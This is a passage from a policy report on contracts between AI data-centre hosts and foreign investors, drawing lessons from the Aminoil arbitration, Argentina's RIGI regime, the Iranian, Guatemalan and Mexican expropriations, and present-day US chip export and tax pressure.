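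The state's terms did improve. Under a 1973 draft agreement, Aminoil's tax rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. Parliament never ratified the draft, but Aminoil promised by letter to treat it as effective. In late 1974 the Gulf states raised royalties to 20 per cent and tax to 85 per cent. Aminoil's oil was heavy, high in sulphur and expensive to refine, and the company said it would lose money on every barrel on those terms.

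Kuwait replied that the company was earning a windfall from the jump in oil prices. Aminoil's yearly profit had risen from about $4 million in 1973 to about $41 million in 1976, according to Reuter, Sultan and Fitzmaurice (1982), *Ad-Hoc-Award, Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)*. (The printed figures are a thousand times larger, evidently by mistake.) In April 1977 the company asked to keep $18–20 million a year. Kuwait offered $4.5–6 million, later raised to $7.5 million. In June, under threat of a shutdown, Aminoil proposed to hand over its assets without payment in return for a ten-year service contract, but the two sides could not agree on that either. On 19 September Kuwait ended the concession by decree, took the assets and set up a committee to assess fair compensation.

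The 1948 contract provided for arbitration in London and relied on the British Political Resident in the Persian Gulf to appoint an arbitrator if necessary, but that office no longer existed. The two sides did not agree on a new tribunal in Paris until 1979. Aminoil claimed almost $2.6 billion for the takeover, plus $423 million in royalties and taxes that it said it had overpaid.

The tribunal accepted that a state can promise not to nationalise. It also rejected Kuwait's argument that Article 17 was a relic of British protection, because Kuwait had confirmed it since. But the majority held that such a serious promise had to be explicit and limited in time. Article 17 used general words and ran for 60 years. The majority therefore read it as banning only confiscation, meaning seizure without fair payment, and found the takeover lawful. It added that the concession had changed over the years,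 with both sides' consent, into a contract that gave the state a stronger position.

Gerald Fitzmaurice, the third arbitrator, disagreed with the majority and thought the clause plainly covered any early termination, with or without compensation. The lawyer Francis Mann called the majority's reading a distortion of plain language. Fitzmaurice and Mann's reading fits the wording better, since "any other act whatever" is hard to read as "any act without compensation". The majority's approach is easier to defend as policy, because a few general words should not bind a country's governments until 2008 on whether to end a concession early.

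The money mattered more to both sides than the wording. *Aminoil Revisited* (Hunter and Sinclair, 2005) explains the calculation, which Hunter knew well because he had been one of Kuwait's lawyers. The tribunal allowed Aminoil a reasonable profit of $10 million a year instead of the profits the company had forecast. It valued the business at $206 million and subtracted the $123 million that Aminoil owed Kuwait, which left $83 million. Yearly interest of 7.5 per cent and another 10 per cent for inflation raised the total to about $179 million, which Kuwait paid by cheque.

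The old contract could also have ruined Aminoil. Article 3 tied its dollar payments to the price of gold, which was $35 an ounce in 1948 and about $226 in 1978. A royalty of $2.50 a ton would have risen to about $16. The 1973 agreement had abolished this gold clause, but Aminoil argued that the agreement was invalid. Kuwait replied that, if so, the gold clause still applied and Aminoil owed it $1,868 million. Hunter and Sinclair suspect that Kuwait made this claim mainly to make Aminoil consider the consequences of its own argument.

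The award shows that general words such as "the state shall not alter this agreement" are a poor guide to what a tribunal will decide. Investors will now ask for an explicit promise not to nationalise. A host that doesn't intend to make that promise should state in the contract that it may take over the project and what it would pay.

### Argentina's 30-year promise

Calvo's own country now offers large investors much of what he opposed. The Large Investment Incentive Regime, known by its Spanish initials RIGI, dates from 2024. Argentina's Foreign Ministry's *Investment Promotion Regime Extended and Enlarged* (2026) lists its main terms:

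- The standard minimum investment is $200 million, and the company must spend 40 per cent of the minimum within two years of approval.
- Federal income tax is 25 per cent instead of 35, and the tax on dividends falls to 3.5 per cent after eight years.
- Capital goods enter free of import duty, and after three to four years the company can keep all its export earnings outside the official currency market.
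- Tax, customs and exchange rules stay fixed for 30 years, and the company can take disputes to international arbitration.

In 2026 the government extended the entry period to 8 July 2027 by decree and opened the regime to new oil and gas production projects.

Argentina has reason to go this far because it has changed its currency controls and defaulted on its debts so often that few investors would build there on an ordinary promise. Investors have also brought more arbitration cases against it than against almost any other state.

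At the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example, the lower rate would cut income tax from $90 million to $64 million in a normal year. In a boom year, it would cut the tax by about $160 million. These figures assume that the profit is reported in Argentina. If a foreign affiliate owns the chips, there would be very little profit in Argentina to tax at either rate.

The length of the freeze is harder to justify than the rate. Thirty years is more than seven presidential terms. If chips last five years, the freeze also covers five later rounds of chip purchases that the company has not promised to make. But RIGI freezes tax, customs and currency rules, so a future government should have more room to change labour or safety law. An investor could still argue that a costly enough safety rule amounts to a tax.

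Stargate Argentina would be the regime's largest test in computing. In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy, an Argentine company, signed a letter of intent for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts in Patagonia, with an investment of up to $25 billion under RIGI. OpenAI would buy computing from the site but not fund it, so Sur Energy and its partners would have to find the money. The project depends on that letter, and a letter of intent normally does not oblige anyone to build or buy.

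RIGI's spending deadline is a weak test for a project of this size. The developer has to spend only 40 per cent of the $200 million minimum by then, which is $80 million, or about 0.3 per cent of $25 billion. The closing date also encourages a developer to enter the regime before it has a firm customer. A host could avoid both problems by applying the frozen terms only to buildings and chips the company has paid for. A company that announced $25 billion and spent $80 million would then have protection for $80 million.

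If the deal collapses, it matters whether compensation is based on what the company spent or on the profits it expected. Hunter and Sinclair imagine a new government cancelling a company's 25-year railway licence before the company has built much. They write that some modern tribunals might still award it 25 years of lost profits. They contrast this with a case against Canada, in which the investor had spent a little over $1 million, first claimed more than $100 million and received about $6 million. A compute contract can remove the uncertainty by limiting compensation to what the company has spent and not yet recovered, plus a reasonable return.

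### New Clark City

In April 2026 the Philippines joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to organise AI supply chains among trusted countries. The plan included a 4,000-acre industrial zone (about 16 square kilometres) at New Clark City, north of Manila. The dispute was over whether Philippine law would apply there.

Early reports said that American law would apply inside the zone and that the site would have diplomatic immunity. The Philippine government refused those terms. Other reported terms were an initial rent-free period and a lease of up to 99 years, the same length as Firestone's lease in Liberia. The zone became the subject of a Senate inquiry.

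Choosing American law for a contract is common. Chile guaranteed Kennecott's loans under New York law, and many lenders insist on New York or English law because they know how the courts there read contracts. The choice determines how judges interpret the parties' promises. Applying American law to a piece of territory is a much larger step, because Philippine labour inspectors and tax auditors would have no authority there. If the territory also had diplomatic immunity, they would need permission to enter, as they would at an embassy. A host in that position would fail the regulation test of capture from the start.

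American companies at such a site must protect their designs from theft and obey the conditions of American export licences, and a case in the Philippine courts can take many years. Arbitration would address the delay and strict security rules under Philippine law could address the other concerns, and neither requires the host to give up its jurisdiction.

The lease is also longer than an investor needs, because extending it beyond 30 years barely lowers the yearly cost of the buildings. For that small saving, the Philippines would give up the chance to reconsider the use of the land until the next century.

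Smith (2026), in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*, describes the situation in late November. Before President Trump's visit that month, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said the hub was not on the agenda. Trump claimed a major trade deal as he left, but the Philippine ambassador in Washington said nobody had signed anything. Trade officials were still aiming for a framework agreement by the end of the year.

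People protested against Pax Silica in Manila and several provincial cities, and Human Rights Watch counted at least 245 arrests around the protests during the summit. The network opposing the deal asked the government to publish its draft, but the presidential palace instead invited students to submit a position paper. Smith argues in an opinion piece that the government should start by publishing the draft, since people cannot comment on an agreement they have not read.

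Smith also acknowledges Manila's reasons for wanting the deal. Chinese ships are pressuring Philippine crews in the South China Sea, and processing minerals at home would earn more than exporting ore. The state agency that manages former military bases expects the project to create more than 130,000 jobs. But Clark was once an American military base, and in 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have let American forces stay. The government can use that vote in negotiations, because a deal that senators and voters see as foreign rule may not outlast the government that signs it. An investor therefore has its own reasons to accept Philippine law.

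### Data embassies and Próspera

A host can offer foreign customers legal protection without exempting a whole territory. Estonia keeps copies of its most important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that protects the space much like an embassy. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would extend this "data embassy" idea to the commercial market. In one version, a foreign customer's data would stay under the law of the customer's country, while the data centre's operator remained under Saudi law.

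Such a law could reassure the wary foreign buyers in Lokshin's model. The immunity should cover the data but not the building, because an inspector can check the fire doors and the electricity meter without reading anyone's files.

Honduras gave away much more in a 2013 law for special zones that could write many of their own regulations and settle disputes through arbitration. An American company founded one of them, Próspera, on the island of Roatán. The Honduran Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the company filed an ICSID claim for about $10.8 billion, roughly a third of the country's yearly output. It argues that Honduras had promised it 50 years of legal stability. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but leaving does not end a case already under way. In 2025 the tribunal ruled that the company did not have to try the Honduran courts first, a step Calvo would have required.

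Any award may be far smaller than the claim. Even so, a government elected to abolish the zones has had to defend that decision before foreign arbitrators for years.

### Freezing the tax rate and little else

A lender who finances a data centre needs a predictable tax bill, and a state can provide one without freezing the rest of its law. For the 100-megawatt site, an illustrative clause could contain these terms:

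- For five years after each delivery of chips, the company pays income tax at no more than 25 per cent and writes the chips off over five years. Replacing the chips on schedule renews the promise, up to 25 years in all.
- The state may change any other law, including those on safety, energy and labour, and the company complies at its own cost.
- If a new rule applies only to this company, or works as a tax on data centres, the company can deduct its cost from the tax it owes.

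The table applies the clause to some later changes in the law. The costs are this report's own estimates for a normal year.

| Later change | Cost to the company | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax rises to 30 per cent for all companies | $13 million | The state, because this company still pays 25 |
| Companies must write chips off over ten years instead of five | $80 million | The state |
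| Large users must cut their power by a quarter for 50 hours a year when the grid is short | $1.5 million in lost sales | The company |
| A safety law requires ten more staff at $60,000 each | $0.6 million | The company |
| Data centres alone pay a new "efficiency fee" of $20 a megawatt-hour | $14 million | The state, because the fee is a tax |
| New rules on prices between related companies bring $100 million of profit back into the country | $25 million | The company |

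The second row shows why freezing the rate alone would not satisfy a lender. A government could leave the rate at 25 per cent and more than double the tax by slowing the write-off, which would make the company appear to earn much more than it did. The last row protects the host, because if the clause froze every tax rule, the company could keep moving its profit abroad by any method that was legal when it signed.

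A carbon tax on all large electricity users would be harder to classify. If the company used most of the power, it would call the charge a tax on data centres, while the government would call it energy law. The contract can settle this with a threshold, for example by treating a charge as a tax on the company whenever the company would pay more than half of the revenue.

The company's strongest objection is that regulation can ruin a project as thoroughly as taxation. The clause would allow a government to cut the site's power for eight hours a day and would leave the investor with no remedy. To deal with this, the tax promise could last longer if new rules that apply to everyone cost the site more than 5 per cent of normal revenue in a year, or about $52 million. The extension would make up part of the loss. The state could still pass such rules, and ordinary safety and labour rules would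 cost far less than the limit.

The contract also needs to set the price the state would pay in a takeover. If that price is the company's unrecovered costs plus a reasonable return, the costs alone would be about $2.6 billion at the end of year 2 and $600 million at the end of year 5, just before the company buys new chips. Without such a rule, the company could claim its lost profits. If it persuaded a tribunal that a boom would last another 25 years, the claim at the end of year 5 would be worth about $11 billion.

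Arbitration can then be fairly narrow. The tribunal would decide whether a charge is a tax and how much the state owes after a takeover, and the host's courts and regulators would handle safety, labour and energy. The state should be able to bring its own claims, as Kuwait did when its claims reduced Aminoil's award by $123 million, and both sides should publish the result. The contract should also name an institution to appoint the arbitrators if one side refuses, and a replacement in case that institution no longer exists.

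## Preparing for pressure from the company's own government

An arbitration clause binds the company and the host, but not the company's home state, which can still block trade, withhold loans or try to remove the host's government. Between 1938 and 1954, Mexico, Iran and Guatemala each faced this kind of pressure after taking over foreign oil or land. Mexico kept its oil, but the governments of Iran and Guatemala fell.

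### Iran, 1951–54

Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the oil industry in March 1951, and Mohammad Mossadegh became prime minister the next month. The nationalisation law let the government set aside up to a quarter of its net oil revenue for compensation. Talks later broke down over whether compensation should cover the profits that the company, now called Anglo-Iranian, had expected to earn until 1993.

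The company withdrew its British staff and threatened to sue anyone who bought Iranian oil. Britain restricted Iran's use of its sterling and stopped exporting sugar and steel to Iran. In 1952 British forces forced a tanker carrying Iranian oil into Aden, a British colony, where a court gave the cargo to the company. Courts in Venice and Tokyo refused to do the same with other cargoes, but few ships tried to carry Iranian oil. Iran's output fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952. The major companies made up the loss from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, so their customers were barely affected.

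American and British intelligence chiefs approved a coup on 19 June 1953, followed by Winston Churchill on 1 July and President Eisenhower on 11 July. Mossadegh fell on 19 August. In 1954 a consortium took over running Iran's oil industry for 25 years. Anglo-Iranian held 40 per cent, American companies 40, Shell 14 and a French company 6. Iran kept legal ownership of the oil and received half the profits, the same share Saudi Arabia had obtained in 1950 without nationalisation. Iran also agreed to pay Anglo-Iranian £25 million, and the other companies were to pay Anglo-Iranian about $600 million over time for their shares.

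### Guatemala, 1952–54

In June 1952 Guatemala passed a land reform that let the government redistribute unused land on large estates. Owners would receive bonds for the value they had declared for tax. Early in 1953 the government took 233,973 acres from United Fruit at Tiquisate, near the Pacific coast. Time reported that the government offered $594,572, or $2.54 an acre, in 25-year bonds paying 3 per cent. If the principal was due only at maturity, the bonds were worth about $370,000 to an investor who wanted a 6 per cent return.

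In 1954 the American government billed Guatemala $15,854,849 for land taken from United Fruit, according to Time. That was nearly 27 times Guatemala's offer and more than United Fruit's unofficial valuation of $11.5 million. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), the company had declared low values to avoid taxes, so it was objecting to an offer based on its own figures. It had a better argument for holding idle land, because a soil disease kept ruining its plantations and it needed fresh ground to move to.

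In March 1953, Guillermo Toriello, Guatemala's ambassador in Washington, defended the price. He said that the declared value was fair payment, that the government had also expropriated land of his own, and that the company could rent back nationalised land if it needed more. According to the State Department's record of the talk, the American side described the land dispute as subsidiary to Communist influence in Guatemala's government, which Toriello denied. That August, Guatemala ordered the expropriation of another 174,000 acres on the Atlantic side, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Guatemala to the Department of State*. Most of it was forest, and the company expected to keep 89,000 acres there, of which 4,000 grew bananas.

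On 17 June 1954, a few hundred men under Carlos Castillo Armas invaded Guatemala from Honduras with help from the CIA. President Jacobo Arbenz resigned ten days later, and Castillo Armas gave United Fruit its land back. Stephen Streeter, writing for History Cooperative, reviews the evidence that Guatemala's army could easily have beaten the invaders but chose to abandon Arbenz. Many officers disliked the unrest that followed the land reform, and they feared that a victory would bring a much larger American intervention.

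### Mexico, 1938–47

In March 1938 Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a wage award that gave oil workers $7.3 million more a year. The foreign oil companies refused to comply, and on 18 March President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them. Shell's subsidiary Mexican Eagle produced more than 60 per cent of the country's oil, and American companies produced about 30 per cent.

*The Empire Struck Back* (Maurer 2011) challenges the usual view that Mexico won cheaply against companies that Washington had deserted. According to the working version, the American companies had little to lose by defying the court because their fields were declining and expensive. They also wanted to warn unions and governments in countries where they earned more, such as Venezuela.

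The companies organised an embargo that halved Mexico's oil exports, and Nazi Germany became Mexico's main customer, according to the State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*. But courts in the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands refused to stop cargoes of Mexican oil. In France, Mexican Eagle won at first, then lost on appeal and had to compensate the distributors whose oil it had held up for ten months. Mexico's demand for fuel was also rising quickly, so the state company could sell at home.

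Washington pressed Mexico mainly through its silver purchases. In 1936, silver sales provided 24 per cent of the Mexican government's revenue, about twice as much as oil taxes. After the expropriation, Secretary of State Cordell Hull moved to stop American purchases. Maurer writes that the Treasury suspended them and lowered the price it supported from 45 cents an ounce to 43. The State Department account gives more weight to the resistance from Hull's own ambassador and the Treasury that eventually made him back down. It adds that Washington accepted Mexico's right to expropriate if it paid compensation.

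Mexico settled with its opponents separately. In 1940 Sinclair, an American company, accepted $8 million and the right to buy 20 million barrels at 25 cents a barrel below the market price, a discount worth another $5 million. In April 1942 Mexico agreed to pay the other American companies about $29 million. The British did not settle until 1947 and eventually received about $130 million, including interest.

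Maurer argues that Mexico overpaid. Adjusted for later inflation, the British settlement was worth $43.6 million in 1938, while the stock market had valued Mexican Eagle at $12.2 million in 1936. That comparison probably exaggerates the overpayment, because the company did not win the right to develop the federal part of its best field, Poza Rica, until 1937. Investors in 1936 also knew that Mexico's constitution claimed the country's oil for the nation, so fear of seizure may already have lowered the share price.

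Mexico did not gain much at first. Excluding taxes on fuel sold at home, the government's oil revenue exceeded its earlier level only once in the first eight years. Oil workers' real pay in 1944 was about the same as in 1937.

### Why Mexico's expropriation held

| | Iran | Guatemala | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment offered | Claims to come out of a share of oil revenue | $594,572 in bonds for the Tiquisate land | Compensation promised, amount to be agreed |
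| Economic pressure | Boycott cut output by about 97 per cent | Foreign banks refused loans for the new road | Boycott halved exports, and silver sales came under threat |
| Main fear in Washington | Soviet influence | Soviet influence | Mexico siding with Germany |
| Outcome | Coup, then a consortium | Coup, then the land returned | State kept the oil and paid |

The simplest explanation for the difference is the outside threat. President Franklin Roosevelt worried that harsh treatment would push Mexico toward Germany, and once the war began in Europe, his government pressed the companies to settle. In the 1950s American officials also feared that a rival power would gain influence, but they saw the governments of Iran and Guatemala as the danger. They also had a new tool in the CIA, which was created in 1947.

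Economics mattered too. Mexico could use its oil at home, but Iran exported nearly all of its oil and could not. The companies also had more to recover in Iran than in Mexico's declining fields. Favourable court rulings explain less, because Iran won in Venice and Tokyo and still could not sell its oil. Three cases are too few to rank these causes with confidence, but a host should probably worry most about a dispute that its investor's government sees as part of a contest with a rival.

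### Did the companies cause the coups?

Historians have debated for decades whether Washington intervened in Guatemala to protect United Fruit or to fight Communism. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, both owned shares in the company. The journalists Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer argued in 1982 that United Fruit's lobbying was decisive because it made officials pay attention to a country they would otherwise have ignored.

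Later archival work suggests the company mattered less to the coup. Piero Gleijeses found that US officials cared about the company's trouble but worried more that land reform would let Communists organise the peasants and that neighbouring countries would copy it. José Manuel Fortuny, who had led Guatemala's Communist party, told him, "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas." Streeter also notes that the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against United Fruit as soon as the coup was over, which would be odd if the government had staged the coup to rescue the company.

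The dates also fit this view, since the CIA's director approved a first plan to overthrow Arbenz in August 1952, about six months before Guatemala took the company's land at Tiquisate. The land reform had passed by that August, though, so the company already knew to expect a seizure.

American officials often did not separate protecting American companies from opposing Communism. Leddy's State Department memorandum attributed a possible revision of an American electricity company's contract to a congressional committee "dominated by Communists". Eisenhower wrote in his memoir, *Mandate for Change*, that expropriation does not by itself prove Communism, citing Mexico. In the same passage he called the payment offered to United Fruit "woefully inadequate". A government that thinks this way can treat a contract dispute as evidence of hostile influence, and the company then does not need to lobby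 for a coup.

Iran is harder to judge, because the British government owned most of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer who ran the coup, wrote that the first plan came from the company. The historian Ervand Abrahamian argues that the British and American governments wanted above all to keep control of oil out of Iranian hands. Mark Gasiorowski, another historian, thinks the Americans acted out of fear of a Communist takeover. Abrahamian can be right about Britain and Gasiorowski about the United States, since Britain wanted the oil back and needed American help to get it.

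### What investors seemed to know

*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) tests whether share prices moved when officials secretly approved a coup. It covers five countries where the CIA had tried to change a government that had seized property from a publicly traded multinational, and where the planning documents are now public. The study uses 22 dates from these documents on which a leader or intelligence chief approved, funded or cancelled an operation.

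For each company, they calculated an exposure, the value of its seized assets divided by its stock market value. They also measured how far its shares beat the return expected from general market movements. The results below are for a hypothetical company whose assets had all been seized.

| Country | Gain after 4 days | Gain after 16 days | Clear of chance after 4 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 7.4% | 20.2% | Yes |
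| Guatemala | 16.5% | 18.6% | Yes |
| Congo | 22.7% | 25.8% | Only weakly |
| Chile | 1.7% | 1.0% | No |
| Cuba | −1.4% | 1.5% | No |
| Average | 9.4% | 13.4% | Yes |

Real companies gained less because they had lost only part of their assets. Guatemala had seized about 15 per cent of United Fruit's value by this measure, so each approval raised the company's shares by about 2.4 per cent. United Fruit was worth $531 million, so the gain was about $13 million, nearly as much as Washington's entire claim for the Tiquisate land. Anglo-Iranian's shares rose by about 2.3 per cent.

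The pattern is hard to explain as luck. Moving the dates forwards or backwards by five to 40 days made the effect disappear. Cancelling an operation lowered the share price. Eight of the 22 events were followed by returns in the top tenth of the normal range, compared with about two expected by chance. In the successful coups, about three quarters of the gain came before the coup.

Dube and colleagues cannot tell who was trading or how the secret got out. They say the gains show that companies had a motive to lobby, but don't show that lobbying decided anything. The sample is small and includes only three dates for Iran, all within a month. Their statement that companies always recovered their property after a successful coup is too strong, because Anglo-Iranian got back 40 per cent of its position and Chile's junta paid the copper companies instead of returning the mines.

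In *Commercial Imperialism*, Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) studied who else gained from CIA interventions. They recorded every year between 1947 and 1989 in which the CIA had installed a country's current leader or was helping to keep that leader in power. Of 166 countries, 51 had at least one such year. They compared each country's imports from the United States, relative to its income, in years with and without this support, controlling for worldwide changes, distance, trade agreements and Soviet interventions.

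A country's imports from the United States were about a third higher in years with CIA support. (The paper gives 29 per cent, but its estimate of 0.293 is in logarithms, which corresponds to 34 per cent.) Total imports did not change, so American goods replaced goods from elsewhere. The country's exports to the United States did not rise. The increase in imports was largest for goods that American firms were relatively bad at producing, and in countries where the government spent a large share of national income. Berger and colleagues conclude that governments were buying American products they would not otherwise have chosen. Extra American aid and loans explain at most 16 per cent of the effect.

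The result depends partly on the method. When Berger and colleagues compared only the years just before and after a change in CIA support, the estimate fell to 0.085 and was no longer statistically significant. They expect this test to understate the effect, because the CIA was active for only part of those years. The CIA may also have intervened where American trade was already falling, though the result held when they checked for this. The study averages very different operations, from election funding to coups, and counts only those that worked.

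Berger and colleagues' finding about government purchases is the most useful one for a modern host, because home-state influence may appear in what ministries buy as well as in how the government treats one investor. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. That promise by itself is weak evidence of pressure, since American chips are the best available and Europe would have bought many of them anyway.

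### Export licences for AI chips

Washington's strongest means of pressure on a compute host is the export licence. Since late 2023 the United States has required one for advanced AI chips going to the Gulf states, Armenia and several dozen other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it that May and began negotiating country by country.

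The same month, the United Arab Emirates agreed a framework with Washington for a planned 5,000-megawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to tighten its rules against passing chips on to others, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati group G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, 35,000 chips draw about 70 megawatts. That is 7 per cent of the first 1,000 megawatts planned in Abu Dhabi, so the UAE needs further permission from Washington for nearly all the capacity it has announced.

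Armenia signed a memorandum on AI and semiconductors with the United States in August 2025, and Washington then approved chips for Armenia's planned site in stages. Malaysia did not need a licence for most purchases, but in 2025 American officials were considering requiring one because they suspected that smugglers were sending chips through the country to China. A host can give Washington less reason to restrict its purchases by policing diversion itself, as Malaysia did that July when it introduced its own permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips.

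The American concern is legitimate, since a chip that reaches a Chinese military laboratory is hard to recover. But a licence system built for security can serve other purposes. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries that keep digital taxes.

A refused licence takes effect when a site's chips need replacing, so Washington's influence over the site grows as the chips age. The host can reduce this risk by spreading its purchases. If Armenia replaced a fifth of its planned 50,000 chips each year, a one-year refusal would delay 10,000 replacements, rather than all 50,000 if they were due at once. But the host is strongest against the company in the months after a large delivery, and spreading purchases removes that period.

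Licensing rules can also undermine a host's plan to take over a failed site. American rules can cover the transfer of a chip to a new user inside the same country, so the host may need Washington's permission to run the machines. It is best for the host to ask for that permission before the first shipment, when the company also wants the licence.

### Laws that reach data abroad

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities require an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. Such orders normally need a court's approval and concern particular suspects, and police in most countries have some power of this kind. A provider can challenge an order in court, but only on narrow grounds. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities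 without French consent.

Switching to a Chinese provider would not solve the problem, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. With either provider, the host's practical protection is to hold the encryption keys itself.

### Tariffs and digital taxes

A digital services tax is a charge on the revenue that large technology companies earn in a country, usually from advertising, marketplaces or user data. Governments like it because these companies can report their profits in other countries. The US government objects that the tax's revenue thresholds mean it applies mostly to American firms, and that a company can owe a tax on revenue even when it is losing money.

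The first payments of Canada's digital services tax were due on 30 June 2025, during trade talks with the United States. President Trump broke off the talks on 27 June, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

In its trade agreement with the United States of 26 October 2025, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and not to make American cloud providers and social media platforms pay into a domestic fund. If Washington restricts trade with a third country on security grounds, Malaysia is to take equivalent steps, within limits meant to protect its own interests. Washington may end the agreement and restore higher tariffs if Malaysia signs a trade deal with another country that endangers essential American interests. In return, Malaysia got a tariff of 19 per cent instead of the 25 per cent Trump had threatened.

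A host accepts such terms because it could lose far more from tariffs than it would collect from a levy. A levy of $10 a megawatt-hour on ten 100-megawatt data centres would bring in about $70 million a year. The United States imports roughly $50 billion of goods a year from Malaysia, so each extra percentage point of tariff would cost up to $500 million a year, though American buyers would pay part of that.

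The tariff threat is weaker than it was in 2025. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's country-by-country tariffs did not authorise them. Washington can still impose tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which it has used to investigate digital taxes since 2019.

These agreements leave most of a host's taxing power intact. The government can still charge ordinary income tax, and it can collect the 15 per cent minimum tax itself through a domestic top-up tax. In January 2026 the countries behind the minimum tax exempted American groups from some of its rules but left domestic top-up taxes in place. An electricity levy is easier to defend if it applies to every large user, including smelters and cement works. A host should avoid a charge that only foreign cloud companies would pay, unless it is ready for a trade dispute.

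### Chinese pressure

China can also put pressure on host states. In November 2025 its commerce ministry told Malaysia it had serious concerns about Malaysia's agreement with Washington, particularly the promise to follow American trade restrictions. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, so Malaysia risks losing trade whichever side it offends.

In October 2025 China also announced controls on goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in chipmaking equipment and many other machines. Exporters would have needed Chinese permission, and exports related to advanced chips would have faced closer checks. China suspended these rules for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping. They were aimed mainly at the United States, but any delay would also have hurt a host waiting for chips. Chinese state lenders can apply more direct pressure through the early-repayment clauses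 in many of their contracts.

### Where the comparison with 1953 stops

No government is known to have organised or threatened a coup, or used force against a host, on behalf of a data centre company. The tools described above are public, and most rely on laws that companies and foreign governments can contest. A host that resists this pressure may lose chips or export sales, but its government is unlikely to fall.

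Data centres have still become military targets, though the attacker was the home state's enemy. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre in the Gulf, and Iran's military publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the Emirates. One estimate in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' report puts war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of cover, 19 times the pre-war price. If that is a yearly price, insuring an entire $4 billion site would cost $200 million a year, about a fifth of the site's normal revenue in the earlier 100-megawatt example.

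Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume much cheaper insurance, at 0.5 to 1 per cent of the investment a year. Even so, a long war would move the Emirates from first to sixth in their ranking of ten countries. A host allied with one power should therefore settle in the contract who pays for war insurance and repairs.

### Offering compensation early

Mexico's promise to pay narrowed the dispute from whether it could take the oil to how much it should pay. A compute host can do the same by fixing the takeover price at signing. Otherwise, the two sides' opening figures in the earlier 100-megawatt example could differ by a factor of 18, nearly as much as in Guatemala. The host should also pay any undisputed amount immediately in cash, since United Fruit could fairly call Guatemala's 25-year bonds a poor substitute.

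Under Guatemala's rule, the state pays a company the value it declared for tax, so a company that understates its property loses money if the state takes it over. This deters understatement only if the company thinks a takeover is likely enough. Suppose property tax is 1 per cent a year and the company puts the yearly chance of a takeover at 0.2 per cent. Each $100 million it leaves off the declaration then saves $1 million a year in tax and adds an expected loss of $200,000 a year, so it will understate. Customs declarations and insurance policies are a better check, because the company would have to understate the value of its chips to several parties at once.

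Mexico's separate deal with Sinclair also gave other oil companies a reason to settle. A host government that deals with several cloud companies could offer new terms first to the one that most wants to expand.

### Choosing when to act

Iran nationalised its oil when other producers had enough spare oil to replace it, while Mexico did so shortly before a war in which Washington wanted its friendship. A government cannot create conditions like Mexico's, but it can wait for them. A compute host is in a stronger position while American companies are short of power at home than after a slump. It should also avoid having a new tax fall due during trade negotiations, since the due date of Canada's tax gave Washington an easy target.

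### Using suppliers from more than one country

A second supplier protects a host from Washington only if that supplier uses no American chips or software, which in practice usually means a Chinese one. Washington tries to stop hosts from combining American and Chinese suppliers. In 2024 G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips and withdrew the statement a day later. The American government had just warned that using those chips could break its export rules.

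A host that wants American chips for a large campus will probably have to keep Chinese chips out of it. It can still use European or local firms for storage, networks and software, and keep a small reserve of its own machines.

### Acting with other hosts

Seven banana-exporting countries planned a common export tax in 1974. United Brands, the successor to United Fruit, paid $1.25 million to a Honduran official, and Honduras cut its tax from 50 cents a box to 25. The company needed to win over only one country, and the scheme soon failed.

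Compute hosts would find it even harder to hold a common price, because customers could easily move to a site outside the group. Sharing information is easier. Singapore and Rwanda produced an AI playbook for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, and presented it at the United Nations in September 2024, as Yew and colleagues describe. Such a group could keep a shared file of the licence conditions, tax promises and exclusivity terms that each member has accepted. A government would then know whether the terms it was offered were standard or had been refused by its neighbours.

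## Renegotiating after the investment is made

Such a shared file is most useful to a government that can reopen its own contract. The states that improved their terms usually first found out what the company earned, then looked for another way to run or sell the resource, waited until leaving would hurt the company, and asked for an amount it could afford. High prices and favorable politics also helped, sometimes more than these steps did.

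### Liberia, 2006–08

Liberia's civil war ended in 2003. In 2005, shortly before handing over to an elected government, an interim government signed long-term contracts with Firestone and with Mittal Steel (later ArcelorMittal), which wanted to reopen an iron ore mine. The royalty on the ore depended on a price that Mittal could set itself, which Global Witness' *Update on the Renegotiation of the Mineral Development Agreement* (2007) calls the worst flaw in the contract.

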